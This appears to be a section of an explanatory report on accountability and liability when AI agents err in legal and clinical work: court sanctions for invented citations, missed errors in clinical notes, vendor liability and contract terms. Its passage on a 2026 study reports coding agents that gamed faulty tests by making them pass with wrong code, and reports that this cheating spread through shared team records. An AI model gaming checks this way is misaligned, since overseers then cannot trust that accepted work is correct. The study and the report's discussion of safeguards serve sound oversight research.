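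The argument for letting AI do the checking is strong for written cases. But these cases overstate how well the AI would do in practice, because someone has already collected the relevant facts. In the clinic, an AI checker that reads only the record can't detect a symptom that the scribe left out.

AI checkers are weak at finding omissions even when they have the full transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models performed close to chance when asked whether a clinical note had left something out. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but no method came close to solving the problem.

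The Penda system also missed errors. Reviewing physicians found a diagnostic error in 46.2 per cent of visits where its last verdict on the diagnosis was red, and in 20.5 per cent of visits where it was green. The 80 per cent in the table is therefore optimistic for some tasks. A green verdict is a reason to spend less time on an item, but a clinic that reads no green items won't find out what its checker misses.

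### When agents learn from each other's cheating

A firm may also use several agents that share their work, as in the engagement letter example, and have one check the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how cheating spreads in such teams. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example with code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

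When the agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. Cheating could also start without an example. When agents working alone were told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that had an empty team record and weren't told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

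Vaid also added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But rejecting a cheat did not stop cheating from spreading while other agents could still read the rejected work. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record, 59 cheated too, although the record marked nearly all of the cheats as rejected.

The timing of an honest agent's warning also mattered. When the warning came before the record had labelled the cheat, 20 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 82 per cent when the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

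These rates don't carry over to law or medicine. Every task was a programming problem, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

The underlying problem could plausibly arise wherever an automatic check measures something easier than what the professional wants. If the clinic's software won't close a note until the chest examination field contains text, a scribe can pass the check by writing "lungs clear" when nobody examined the chest, but fails if it correctly leaves the field blank. If other agents then use accepted notes as models, invented examinations could become standard in the clinic's notes. A law firm would run the same risk with a tool that checks whether every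 citation has a page number but not whether the page supports the argument.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents can't see. In a clinic, this could mean comparing a sample of notes with the recordings before using any of the notes as examples. Starting each task with a new agent should also help. Agents that had seen a cheat marked as accepted cheated on 70 per cent of new problems in the same conversation. New agents that had only their predecessors' notes cheated on 39 per cent, not far above the 32 per cent for agents that started with an empty record.

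Deleting rejected work from the shared record seems a sensible precaution, though Vaid did not test whether it stops the spread. The firm should still keep a copy in a log that only its lawyers, not its agents, can read.

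## Who has been disciplined or sanctioned when AI work went wrong?

Most of the public record of AI mistakes in professional work concerns false citations in court filings, because opposing lawyers and the judge can look up an invented case even if a reviewer missed it. Judges have usually punished the lawyer who signed the filing, often along with whoever used the AI and sometimes a supervisor. They have treated law firms less consistently and have paid little attention to the companies that make the tools. Some lawyers have also had their licences suspended. Mistakes by clinicians, and mistakes in which an agent acted on its own, are much harder to see.

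### From a $5,000 penalty to suspension

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), one lawyer did the research with ChatGPT and another signed the brief, which cited invented precedents. The judge imposed a single $5,000 penalty on both lawyers and their firm, according to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026). The lawyers also had to write to their client and to the six judges to whom the brief had falsely attributed opinions.

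Two years later, in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama wrote that reprimands and modest fines were not deterring lawyers. She removed three lawyers from the case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar. Other courts have since gone further. An Oregon judge dismissed a client's claims in December 2025, a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers in June 2026, and Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended another lawyer that November.

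Courts still impose small fines. Another federal appeals court fined a lawyer only $2,500 in February 2026. The heaviest penalties have mostly been for dishonesty as well as false citations, so harsher treatment of the same mistake doesn't fully explain them.

The clearest example is the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). Mike Singh Sethi, an immigration lawyer, filed a brief citing two cases that did not exist. He then asked to correct "typographical errors" by substituting two real cases with similar names, neither of which supported the points he cited it for. At the hearing, his colleague William Rounds repeatedly denied that anyone had used AI before conceding that it was possible. ArcaMax reports that the court suspended both men from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. The judges wrote that they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted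 in their first correction that AI had been used.

The Ninth Circuit expects a lawyer who finds an invented case to tell the court and the opponent immediately and explain where it came from. Quietly replacing it with a real case is not enough. Prompt disclosure spared the lawyers any sanction in an Oregon case, *Green Building Initiative v. Green Globe*, according to Legal AI Governance's *Oregon*.

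### The user, the signer and the supervisor

*Johnson v. Dunn* is the most useful case on how responsibility divides within a team. Matthew Reeves, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two routine points and added the results to motions drafted by his colleague William Cranford. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He didn't know that the citations came from ChatGPT, and he didn't look them up. William Lunsford, who led their practice group, had his name on both motions but never read one and only scanned the other.

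Manasco sanctioned all three. Cranford trusted a senior colleague, as many junior lawyers would, but Manasco found that even a spot check would have exposed the problem. Lunsford ran a team in which everyone assumed somebody else had checked. He also asked to skip the hearing on the false citations before finding out how serious they were.

She released two other Butler Snow lawyers. One was an associate who had received copies of the drafts but hadn't worked on the motions or supervised anyone. Cranford had added the other lawyer's name by mistake. So a name in the signature block doesn't always make a lawyer responsible.

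Some judges distinguish between the lawyer who used AI and those who only signed the filing. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, earlier in 2025, the lawyer who drafted the motions with AI had to pay $3,000 and lost permission to appear in the case. Two colleagues who signed the motions without checking them had to pay $1,000 each.

Unusually, Manasco based the sanctions in *Johnson* on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, because other rules did not clearly apply. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments. But the rule excludes discovery motions, much as SB 574's sanctions section does. Manasco also doubted that Alabama's conduct rule on false statements to a court applied, because it covers only statements a lawyer knows to be false. Inherent power requires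 bad faith or something close to it, and she found that filing invented citations without checking any of them met that standard.

The lawyers in *LNU* had delegated even more. Law graduates without licences wrote the firm's legal arguments, and Sethi and Rounds did not normally check the citations. The firm had banned AI, but the two lawyers eventually conceded that the writers had probably used it. The Ninth Circuit accepted neither the ban nor the delegation as an excuse, because a lawyer who signs and files a false paper breaks the rules no matter how it was drafted. The judges added in a footnote that the firm's system may also have violated California's Rule 5.3, but they did not base the discipline on that rule.

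Whoever signs a court paper is responsible for any invented case it cites, so it makes little difference there whether the AI agent is classed as a tool, an assistant or a contractor.

The same judges expect lawyers to read every authority they cite. They relied on *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 decision in which a California appeals court required lawyers to have "personally read and verified" each citation. SB 574 leaves out the word "read", but a judge could still sanction a California lawyer under the *Noland* standard for citing a case without reading it.

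A careless check by staff doesn't excuse the lawyer who signs the filing either. Legal AI Governance reports that in *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission* (2026), a paralegal had "verified" invented cases by relying on the AI summaries in Google's search results. The Oregon Court of Appeals fined the lawyer $10,000.

### Firms, co-counsel and clients

Manasco also released Butler Snow without sanctions. The firm had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and allowed them to use it for research only with written permission and full checks. After the false citations were discovered, it paid another law firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and that firm found no more invented cases.

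This result may not protect other firms. Under Rule 11, a firm must share responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, but the rule does not cover discovery motions. Butler Snow avoided sanctions because the judge had to use a power that requires bad faith, and she considered only the firm's own conduct. If the motions had not concerned discovery, a good AI policy might not have been enough to protect the firm.

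In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI to prepare an outline that contained false citations, and lawyers at a second firm turned it into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. A special master, appointed to handle part of the case, ordered the firms to pay $31,100 between them but did not sanction any individual lawyer. This seems sensible, since each firm could have caught the mistake and assumed the other had.

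In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, Stephen Brigandi of California ran the plaintiffs' case, and Timothy Murphy, their local lawyer in Oregon, did almost nothing. The plaintiffs' briefs cited 15 nonexistent cases. After the defendants objected, Brigandi filed new versions that deleted the cases but kept the statements of law they had supposedly supported. The judge called this an attempted cover-up. He ordered Brigandi to pay $95,998.72 and Murphy $14,205.66, Vaquill reports.

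Murphy said that he had not worked on, signed or filed the briefs that contained the invented cases, according to the ABA Journal. His lack of involvement violated a local court rule that required him to "meaningfully participate" in the case. The judge added that local lawyers do not ordinarily have to check the lead lawyer's citations. In another case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that both the drafting lawyer and the local lawyer had violated their obligations, but it fined only the drafter. A local lawyer's risk therefore depends on the court's rules and on how much the lawyer participates in the case.

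The client in *Couvrette* lost more than either lawyer. The judge had unrebutted evidence that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. He could not fine her, because Rule 11 bars fining a represented client over the legal arguments in a filing, but he permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, partly because he found that she shared responsibility. Brigandi has since told the court that he never used AI, and the plaintiffs have appealed later rulings in the case.

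Most of the $110,204.38 total was the defendants' legal fees. The rest was a $15,500 fine, which the judge calculated using the rates of $500 per invented case and $1,000 per invented quotation that the Oregon Court of Appeals had set days earlier. He added the fees partly because a lawyer could treat a fixed fine as a cost of doing business. The case is a poor guide to what most lawyers can expect, since the court considered both the conduct and the penalties extreme, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026).

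In June 2025, England's High Court ruled on two cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, and also considered the role of the people who run law firms. In the first case, a barrister had put invented cases into a claim against a London council. In the second, a solicitor had relied on his client's research. According to the New Law Journal (2025), the court decided against contempt proceedings for either lawyer, but said the possible penalties for false material include costs orders, striking out a case and referral to a regulator.

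The judges also told heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone who provides legal services understands their duties when using AI. Edge (2025) explains that courts will ask in future hearings whether those leaders have done so. Managing lawyers have a similar duty under the American Rules 5.1 and 5.3, but an English judge can raise the issue during the case, without waiting for a disciplinary body.

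### What happens to the vendor?

A court can impose Rule 11 sanctions on a lawyer, a law firm or a party to the case, and a software company is usually none of these. In *Teletor Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, the invented citations came from Descrybe.AI, a legal research tool, but the court directed its sanctions order at the lawyer. Choosing a specialist tool may reduce the risk of an invented case, but it doesn't make the vendor subject to sanctions.

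Consumer protection agencies can act against vendors, mainly over what they advertise. The Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which promoted its product as a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $193,000. A vendor that advertised honestly might therefore face no penalty, even if its product made the same mistakes.

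### Suspension by the bar

A judge's sanction usually affects one case or one court. A disciplinary body can stop a lawyer from practising throughout a state, though it generally takes longer. In an early example, Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended Zachariah Crabill in November 2023 for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. Crabill had blamed an intern for false citations, then admitted six days later that he had used ChatGPT.

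In 2026 a tribunal in Ontario suspended Mary Hyun-Soon Lee for six months. Three of the four cases in her urgent family-law motion did not exist, and the fourth contradicted her argument, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Canadian lawyer ‘misled court on AI use’* (2026). She then misled the court and her regulator about how she had prepared the document. She was suspended despite having practised for 30 years without any discipline, according to Mach's *‘Out of character’* (2026).

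Ohio's indefinite suspension of Arleesha Wilson looks harsher but is less informative about AI, because the state's Supreme Court was also punishing her for neglecting clients. Those clients included a couple who had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her over a roofing dispute. In the AI matter, a federal judge asked Wilson for copies of four cases in her brief that the federal court could not find. She sent 1,395 pages of other cases and admitted using AI only when the judge questioned her, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

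The State Bar of California brought formal charges against two lawyers in April 2026 over false citations, and a third accepted a short suspension, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *AI Hallucinations Put Three California Lawyers In State Bar Crosshairs* (2026). Judges elsewhere continue to refer lawyers for discipline. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court did so after finding at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings.

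A suspension by one body can also lead to a suspension by another. Sethi's first suspension covered only the Ninth Circuit. The federal Board of Immigration Appeals then suspended him from the immigration courts for the same six months. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, Mullane (2026) rejected Sethi's argument that less drastic measures would protect the public. Sethi's firm mainly handles immigration cases, so he may well have lost more work from the second suspension than from the first.

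A disciplinary referral doesn't require proof that AI caused the mistake. On December 4, 2026, Nebraska's Supreme Court referred a lawyer to its disciplinary counsel over two invented cases in a criminal appeal. She couldn't explain them but denied that anyone had used generative AI for that part of the brief. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court did not decide where the cases came from. A commercial incident tracker nevertheless listed generative AI as the system involved.

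### What the case counts measure

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known count of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his database listed 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. A version from April listed 1,352.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material that AI invented, and some in which AI use was only alleged. It omits false citations that no court noticed or wrote about. The total is not a count of disciplined lawyers, because it includes people who represented themselves, whom a bar cannot discipline. It is also not an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem.

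About 68 per cent of the cases in early October were from the United States, according to figures Vaquill took from the database. Charlotin finds American court records easier to get, so this share isn't evidence that American lawyers are more careless.

The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. A little over halfway through the fourth quarter, at the time of Robert's article, Charlotin had logged 117. At that pace the quarter would end with about 200, though he may later find more cases from it.

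Charlotin credits the decline mainly to better AI models and does not consider hallucinations a major problem. He is probably right about invented cases. But the Ninth Circuit warned that citing a real case that doesn't support the argument may be more dangerous in the long run, because a lawyer or judge has to read the case closely to notice the error. Some of the decline could therefore be due to errors that are harder to catch.

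British case counts depend heavily on the definition used. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. In November, journalists counted at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

The journalists' count covers more than false citations. In one case, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a mother into a statement that would make a judge weep. The officer lost frontline duties, but the offender's four-year sentence stood.

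### Why clinicians' mistakes are harder to see

A clinical note goes into a confidential record, with no opposing party who has a reason to check it. The next clinician usually can't tell an invented examination from a real one. Probably nobody complains about an error that does no harm. A patient who is harmed may sue, but many such claims settle without a public finding about who or what wrote the note.

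Medical boards also rely heavily on complaints and generally investigate them in private. When a board publishes an order against a physician who signed a false AI-written note, it can describe the offence as poor record-keeping without mentioning AI, so a search of published orders for AI cases would miss it.

A small number of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that clinicians rarely make mistakes with AI. The UC Davis physicians found potentially serious errors in about one in 20 of their AI-drafted notes, and that rate is a better guide to how often the problem arises.

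Even a reviewer who notices a mistake may not stop it. In 2025 Fortune reported that a London patient without diabetes was invited to diabetic eye screening after an AI-generated summary of his records wrongly described him as diabetic. His medical practice said a staff member had spotted the error but accidentally saved the uncorrected version. The patient could see that the invitation was wrong, but he would have been much less likely to discover a false blood pressure reading.

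Some of the best-documented regulatory actions over health software were against companies, as in the Practice Fusion case. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarised patients' records for several Texas hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to tell customers more about its products' accuracy and limits. The case concerned the company's marketing and did not address whether any physician had signed a false summary.

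Private lawsuits, such as the one over Sharp HealthCare's recordings, can also bring problems to light, but they are not professional discipline.

### When an agent did something

In the court cases above, AI produced text and a person then filed it. Two documented incidents turned on what an agent itself did.

In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, the judge held a self-represented man responsible for the confidential files that his AI workspace had opened. He had no law licence, but a lawyer who did the same could also face bar discipline.

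In September 2024, an AI meeting assistant joined an online meeting where physicians at an Ontario hospital were discussing patients. The assistant belonged to a physician who had left the hospital the year before but whose personal email address was still on the recurring invitation. The physician didn't attend, but the assistant recorded the meeting and emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to everyone on the invitation, including other people who no longer worked there. Ontario's privacy commissioner reviewed the breach and recommended that the hospital tighten its control over meetings and unapproved AI tools.

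The Ninth Circuit's focus on who signed a brief doesn't help much with such an incident, because nobody signs the summary that a meeting assistant sends. A regulator has to ask who switched the assistant on, who gave it access to the calendar and who failed to remove the old address. In Ontario, different people did these things, and the physician whose assistant caused the breach no longer worked for the hospital.

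No agent filed a court paper, deleted a record or ordered treatment in either incident. It could be hard for outsiders to recognise such acts as an agent's. If the law firm's agent offers the wrong interview date from a lawyer's email account, the recipient will blame the lawyer, and only the firm's log will show that the agent sent the email.

| Incident | What the AI did | Who answered for it | Under which rule |
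| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Invented cases | Two lawyers and their firm | Federal Rule 11 |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) | Invented citations for two motions | The AI user, the signer and the group leader, but not the firm | The court's inherent power |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025–26) | Invented cases and quotations | Lead and local lawyers; the client lost her claims | Rule 11 and local court rules |
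| *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) | Probably invented and misdescribed cases | The signer and the lawyer who argued the case | Appellate rules; California's conduct rules |
| Pieces Technologies (2024) | Summarised patients' records, allegedly less accurately than advertised | The vendor | Texas consumer protection law |
| Ontario hospital (2024) | Recorded a meeting and emailed patient information | The hospital | Ontario's health privacy law |
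| *Airbnb v. Tillman* (2026) | Opened confidential files | The person who gave it access | A court's protective order |

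## Who pays a client or patient whom an agent has harmed?

Suspending a professional's licence does not compensate the person harmed, who needs a civil claim or a settlement to get money. When a human helper causes the harm, the claim can be fairly simple, because under vicarious liability an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If a nurse carelessly gives the wrong dose, the patient has to prove the nurse's carelessness but not the employer's. The patient can't rely on this rule when an AI agent picks the wrong dose, because the law does not treat software as an employee who can be careless.

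### Why agency law stops at people

As with HIPAA penalties, the obstacle is that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* recognises only persons as agents. According to *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a note in the *Duke Law & Technology Review*, a person in this sense must be able to hold legal rights and owe legal duties. One of the *Restatement*'s illustrations is a dog that fetches beer from a liquor store on its owner's tab. The commentary casts doubt on whether dogs or computer programs can be agents, and attributes practically all of a program's errors to its user.

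The note argues that this comparison no longer fits autonomous systems and that they should count as legal persons. If the law doesn't accept that, someone could put a system in charge of a limited liability company with no human members, and the company would be the legal person. Neither idea would help an injured patient much, because an AI agent with legal personality but no money or insurance isn't worth suing.

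*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues against applying agency law directly to software, partly because that law disciplines agents through lawsuits and lost pay, which don't deter software. The scholars Gervais and Nay take the opposite view, according to the law firm Jones Walker. They point out that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute knowledge to corporations, which have no minds, so courts could also treat AI as an agent if it functions like one.

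Whether software counts as a legal agent may matter less for compensation than this debate suggests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that it can't be one, but stresses that some organisation configured the software, gave it credentials and presented it to the public. Since the software can't owe duties, they have to fall on someone else.

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part II*. The statute doesn't by itself make a clinic liable for harm its agent causes, because the clinic can still argue that it was careful or that something else caused the injury.

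### A refill at the wrong dose

Suppose a physician lowers a patient's dose of blood pressure medication from 10 mg to 5 mg because she feels dizzy. Three months later she asks for a refill, and the clinic's agent copies the 10 mg dose from an old prescription. A physician approves the refill in a batch with forty others. The patient faints on the stairs and breaks her hip, and her losses come to $600,000. She has several possible claims.

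| Defendant | What she must prove | Where the claim may fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The physician | A competent physician would have checked the dose, and checking would have prevented the fall | She might have fallen on 5 mg too |
| The clinic, for the physician's mistake | The physician was careless while working as its employee | The physician may be an independent contractor |
| The clinic, for its own mistake | It was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring the agent | Some states limit this kind of claim to hospitals |
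| The clinic, for what the agent told her | The agent gave her false information, and she reasonably relied on it | The agent may have written only to the physician |
| The vendor, for a defective product | A feasible safer design would have prevented the injury | A court may not treat the software as a product |
| The vendor, as the clinic's agent | The clinic handed the vendor a decision, and the vendor owed her a duty | The physician had the final say |

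The most familiar claim is the one against the physician. An expert witness would testify that a competent physician compares a refill with the current dose, and the clinic's log would show that the physician approved forty refills in two minutes. The physician could answer that every busy clinic works this way, but that defence is weaker than it used to be, because courts have moved from following customary practice towards asking what a competent physician would do with the knowledge and resources available.

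Causation is harder to prove. A very low blood pressure reading in the ambulance would support the patient's case, but a history of falls would weaken it. The physician might also blame the pharmacist, or argue that the patient should have noticed her tablets were twice as strong, which could reduce her damages. If she had only felt dizzy for a week, she might have a valid claim but no lawyer willing to take it, because expert witnesses would cost more than she could win.

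If the physician is an employee, the clinic is vicariously liable for the careless approval, even though it isn't vicariously liable for the software. The physician's approval therefore makes the patient's case easier. If the clinic let its agent send refills without review, as Utah's pilot eventually would in most cases, the patient would have no careless physician to blame and would have to challenge how the clinic or the vendor designed the system.

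The patient could claim that the clinic itself was negligent. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that hospitals owe patients duties of their own, which include keeping equipment safe and enforcing adequate policies. The patient could argue that the queue should have shown the current dose beside the requested one, or that the clinic gave its physicians too little time. Earlier dose errors in the log would be strong evidence, especially if nobody had investigated them. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects the standard of care to change quickly, so a level of oversight that seems reasonable now may seem negligent in a few years.

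Clients of law firms usually have more to prove. If a firm's agent enters the wrong deadline and a client loses the right to sue over a car crash, she generally has to prove that the firm was careless, that she would have won the crash case, and that the other driver could have paid. A client with a 40 per cent chance of winning will usually get nothing, even though that chance was worth something.

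### When the agent's words are the organisation's own

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the claimant did not have to identify a careless employee. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada refused the refund because another page of its website ruled out applications after travel.

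To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as "just a part of Air Canada's website". It found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the discounted price, plus interest and fees.

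Moffatt still had to prove carelessness, but the tribunal inferred it without examining how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot. The airline provided no information about this, and a defendant that did might fare better. The ruling also doesn't bind American judges. It came from a small-claims tribunal and, as Business Law Today acknowledges, isn't a court decision.

The reasoning applies well to a law firm's website. If the firm's agent tells a visitor that she has two years to sue when she has one, and she misses the deadline, she can probably prove a false statement and a loss. The firm would argue that she shouldn't have relied on a reply labeled as AI-generated and not legal advice. That argument would be stronger if the label told her to confirm the deadline with a lawyer.

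The reasoning applies less well to the refill, because the agent made its mistake in a queue that only the physician saw. It would apply if the agent had also written to the patient, "Your usual tablets are ready."

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, someone can bind an organisation if outsiders reasonably believe it has authorised them to act. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects people who deal with a company's AI agent to argue that the agent can bind the company in this way. The argument could help a client whom a law firm's agent has promised a fixed fee, but it wouldn't compensate a patient for an injury such as a broken hip.

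### Suing the vendor over a defective product

The patient could instead argue that the agent was badly designed. She would need to show that a safer design was feasible, such as one that stops whenever a refill differs from the current dose. She could also argue that the vendor failed to warn clinics that the agent sometimes reads old prescriptions. The vendor might answer that it warned the physician and that this was enough, because makers of prescription drugs and medical devices can often meet their duty to warn patients that way.

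Courts developed product liability for physical goods and haven't settled how far it covers software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go ahead. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It also lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it was withdrawing a companion proposal to ease other claims over AI.

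Even if American courts treat agents as products, product liability will help patients much more than clients. It mainly covers injury and property damage, and a client who loses a lawsuit has usually lost only money.

A patient may have another reason to sue the vendor. California caps pain and suffering damages in malpractice cases at $470,000 in 2026 for most nonfatal injuries, but the cap protects health care providers, not software makers.

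### Suing the vendor as the clinic's agent

The best-known attempt to hold an AI vendor liable as its customers' agent is *Mobley v. Workday*, about software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and received only rejections, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination. US employment discrimination law also covers an employer's "agent", and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case proceed on the theory that employers had delegated some hiring decisions to Workday. The alleged agent is the company, which is a legal person, so the problem with the dog doesn't arise.

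On June 22, 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability under California's employment law depends on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the law makes an agent directly liable for its own conduct. These rulings concern whether the claims can go ahead, not whether Workday discriminated.

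In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) proposes a test for whether a vendor is an agent, based on how much of the decision the customer has handed over. A vendor that supplies only a searchable database is a tool provider, while one whose software rejects applicants before anyone looks at them is an agent. If the software only makes recommendations, the vendor is an agent when reviewers almost never override them. Claimants could support that argument with statistics, or with advertisements promising to cut review time by a stated percentage.

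On this test, the refill vendor looks very much like an agent. The physician was free to change any dose but approved forty requests in two minutes, and the vendor may have advertised that speed.

However, the theory seems unlikely to carry over to malpractice. Mobley could rely on statutes that make an employer's agent liable, whereas the patient would have to persuade a court that the vendor owed her a duty of care. Agency also requires that the clinic control the vendor's work. Chang finds enough control in the customer's right to cancel the contract, switch off features, audit results and override decisions. Almost every business customer has some of those rights, so on Chang's reading the requirement excludes very few vendors. The same uncertainty about control affects whether a clinic faces HIPAA penalties for its vendor's mistakes.

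The theory also fails if the clinic itself runs a freely downloadable model because, as Chang notes, the model's publisher has not agreed to act on the clinic's behalf.

### How jurors assign blame

Published verdicts are a poor guide to how these claims would turn out, because most malpractice cases settle privately and the rest can take years. So researchers have tested how members of the public react to hypothetical cases.

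In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers varied whether AI was involved, whether it had detected the problem, and whether participants learned its error rates. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the results for the brain bleed.

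| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56 per cent |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50 per cent |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75 per cent |

Jurors judged a radiologist who missed a bleed more harshly when an AI had correctly flagged it. They were more lenient when they saw evidence that the AI could be wrong, which gives defence lawyers a reason to show a jury its error rates.

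Whether people side with the patient also depends on when the radiologist reads the scan. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up study of 282 people, in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist had disagreed. If the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient. If the radiologist had also read it beforehand, 52.9 per cent did. The patient's injury was the same in both versions, so a second reading can protect the radiologist without helping the patient.

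In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, researcher Grayson Baird worries that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI because doing so has become too risky. Patients would then have more unnecessary tests. Fear of liability could also strengthen automation bias, which review requirements are meant to reduce.

In the refill case, the agent was wrong and the physician went along with it. The experiment closest to this case is in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which tested 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, using data from 2023 and 2024. In the scenario, a cancer patient is harmed after her physician accepts or rejects an AI system's advice to give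 a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful physician could have made the same decision.

Americans gave physicians an average rating of 5.45 for accepting an AI's advice to use the standard dose and 4.74 for rejecting it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the averages were 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, a difference too small to show which choice they rated higher. German physicians, who serve as court-appointed experts in German malpractice cases, also rated accepting and rejecting the nonstandard advice about equally.

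These results suggest that following unusual AI advice isn't especially risky for a physician, but they probably understate the risk in the refill case, because the chemotherapy dose was a deliberate choice and the refill was a copying error that the physician didn't notice. The researchers excluded nearly half of the American participants for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks, under rules they had set in advance. None of these studies reproduces a trial, where jurors hear opposing experts and have to agree.

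### What the contracts do with the bill

A court decides what the patient receives, but who bears the cost depends largely on the contract between the clinic and the vendor, especially any liability cap or indemnity. A liability cap limits what the vendor owes the clinic, often to the fees for a set period. An indemnity is a promise by one side to cover the other's losses from certain claims.

Suppose the clinic pays the vendor $24,000 a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If the patient wins $600,000 from the clinic, the clinic can recover at most $24,000 from the vendor, even if the software caused all of the harm. It may recover nothing if the contract requires a clinician to review every order. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects vendors to seek such terms. A log showing forty approvals in two minutes would be good evidence that the clinic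 broke the review requirement.

A cap on the vendor's liability in its contract with the clinic does not bind the patient, who never signed that contract, so she can still sue the vendor for the full amount. But if the clinic agreed to indemnify the vendor, the vendor can recover what it paid from the clinic. A ruling that makes vendors liable to patients may therefore change little about who finally pays, unless clinics also negotiate better contracts.

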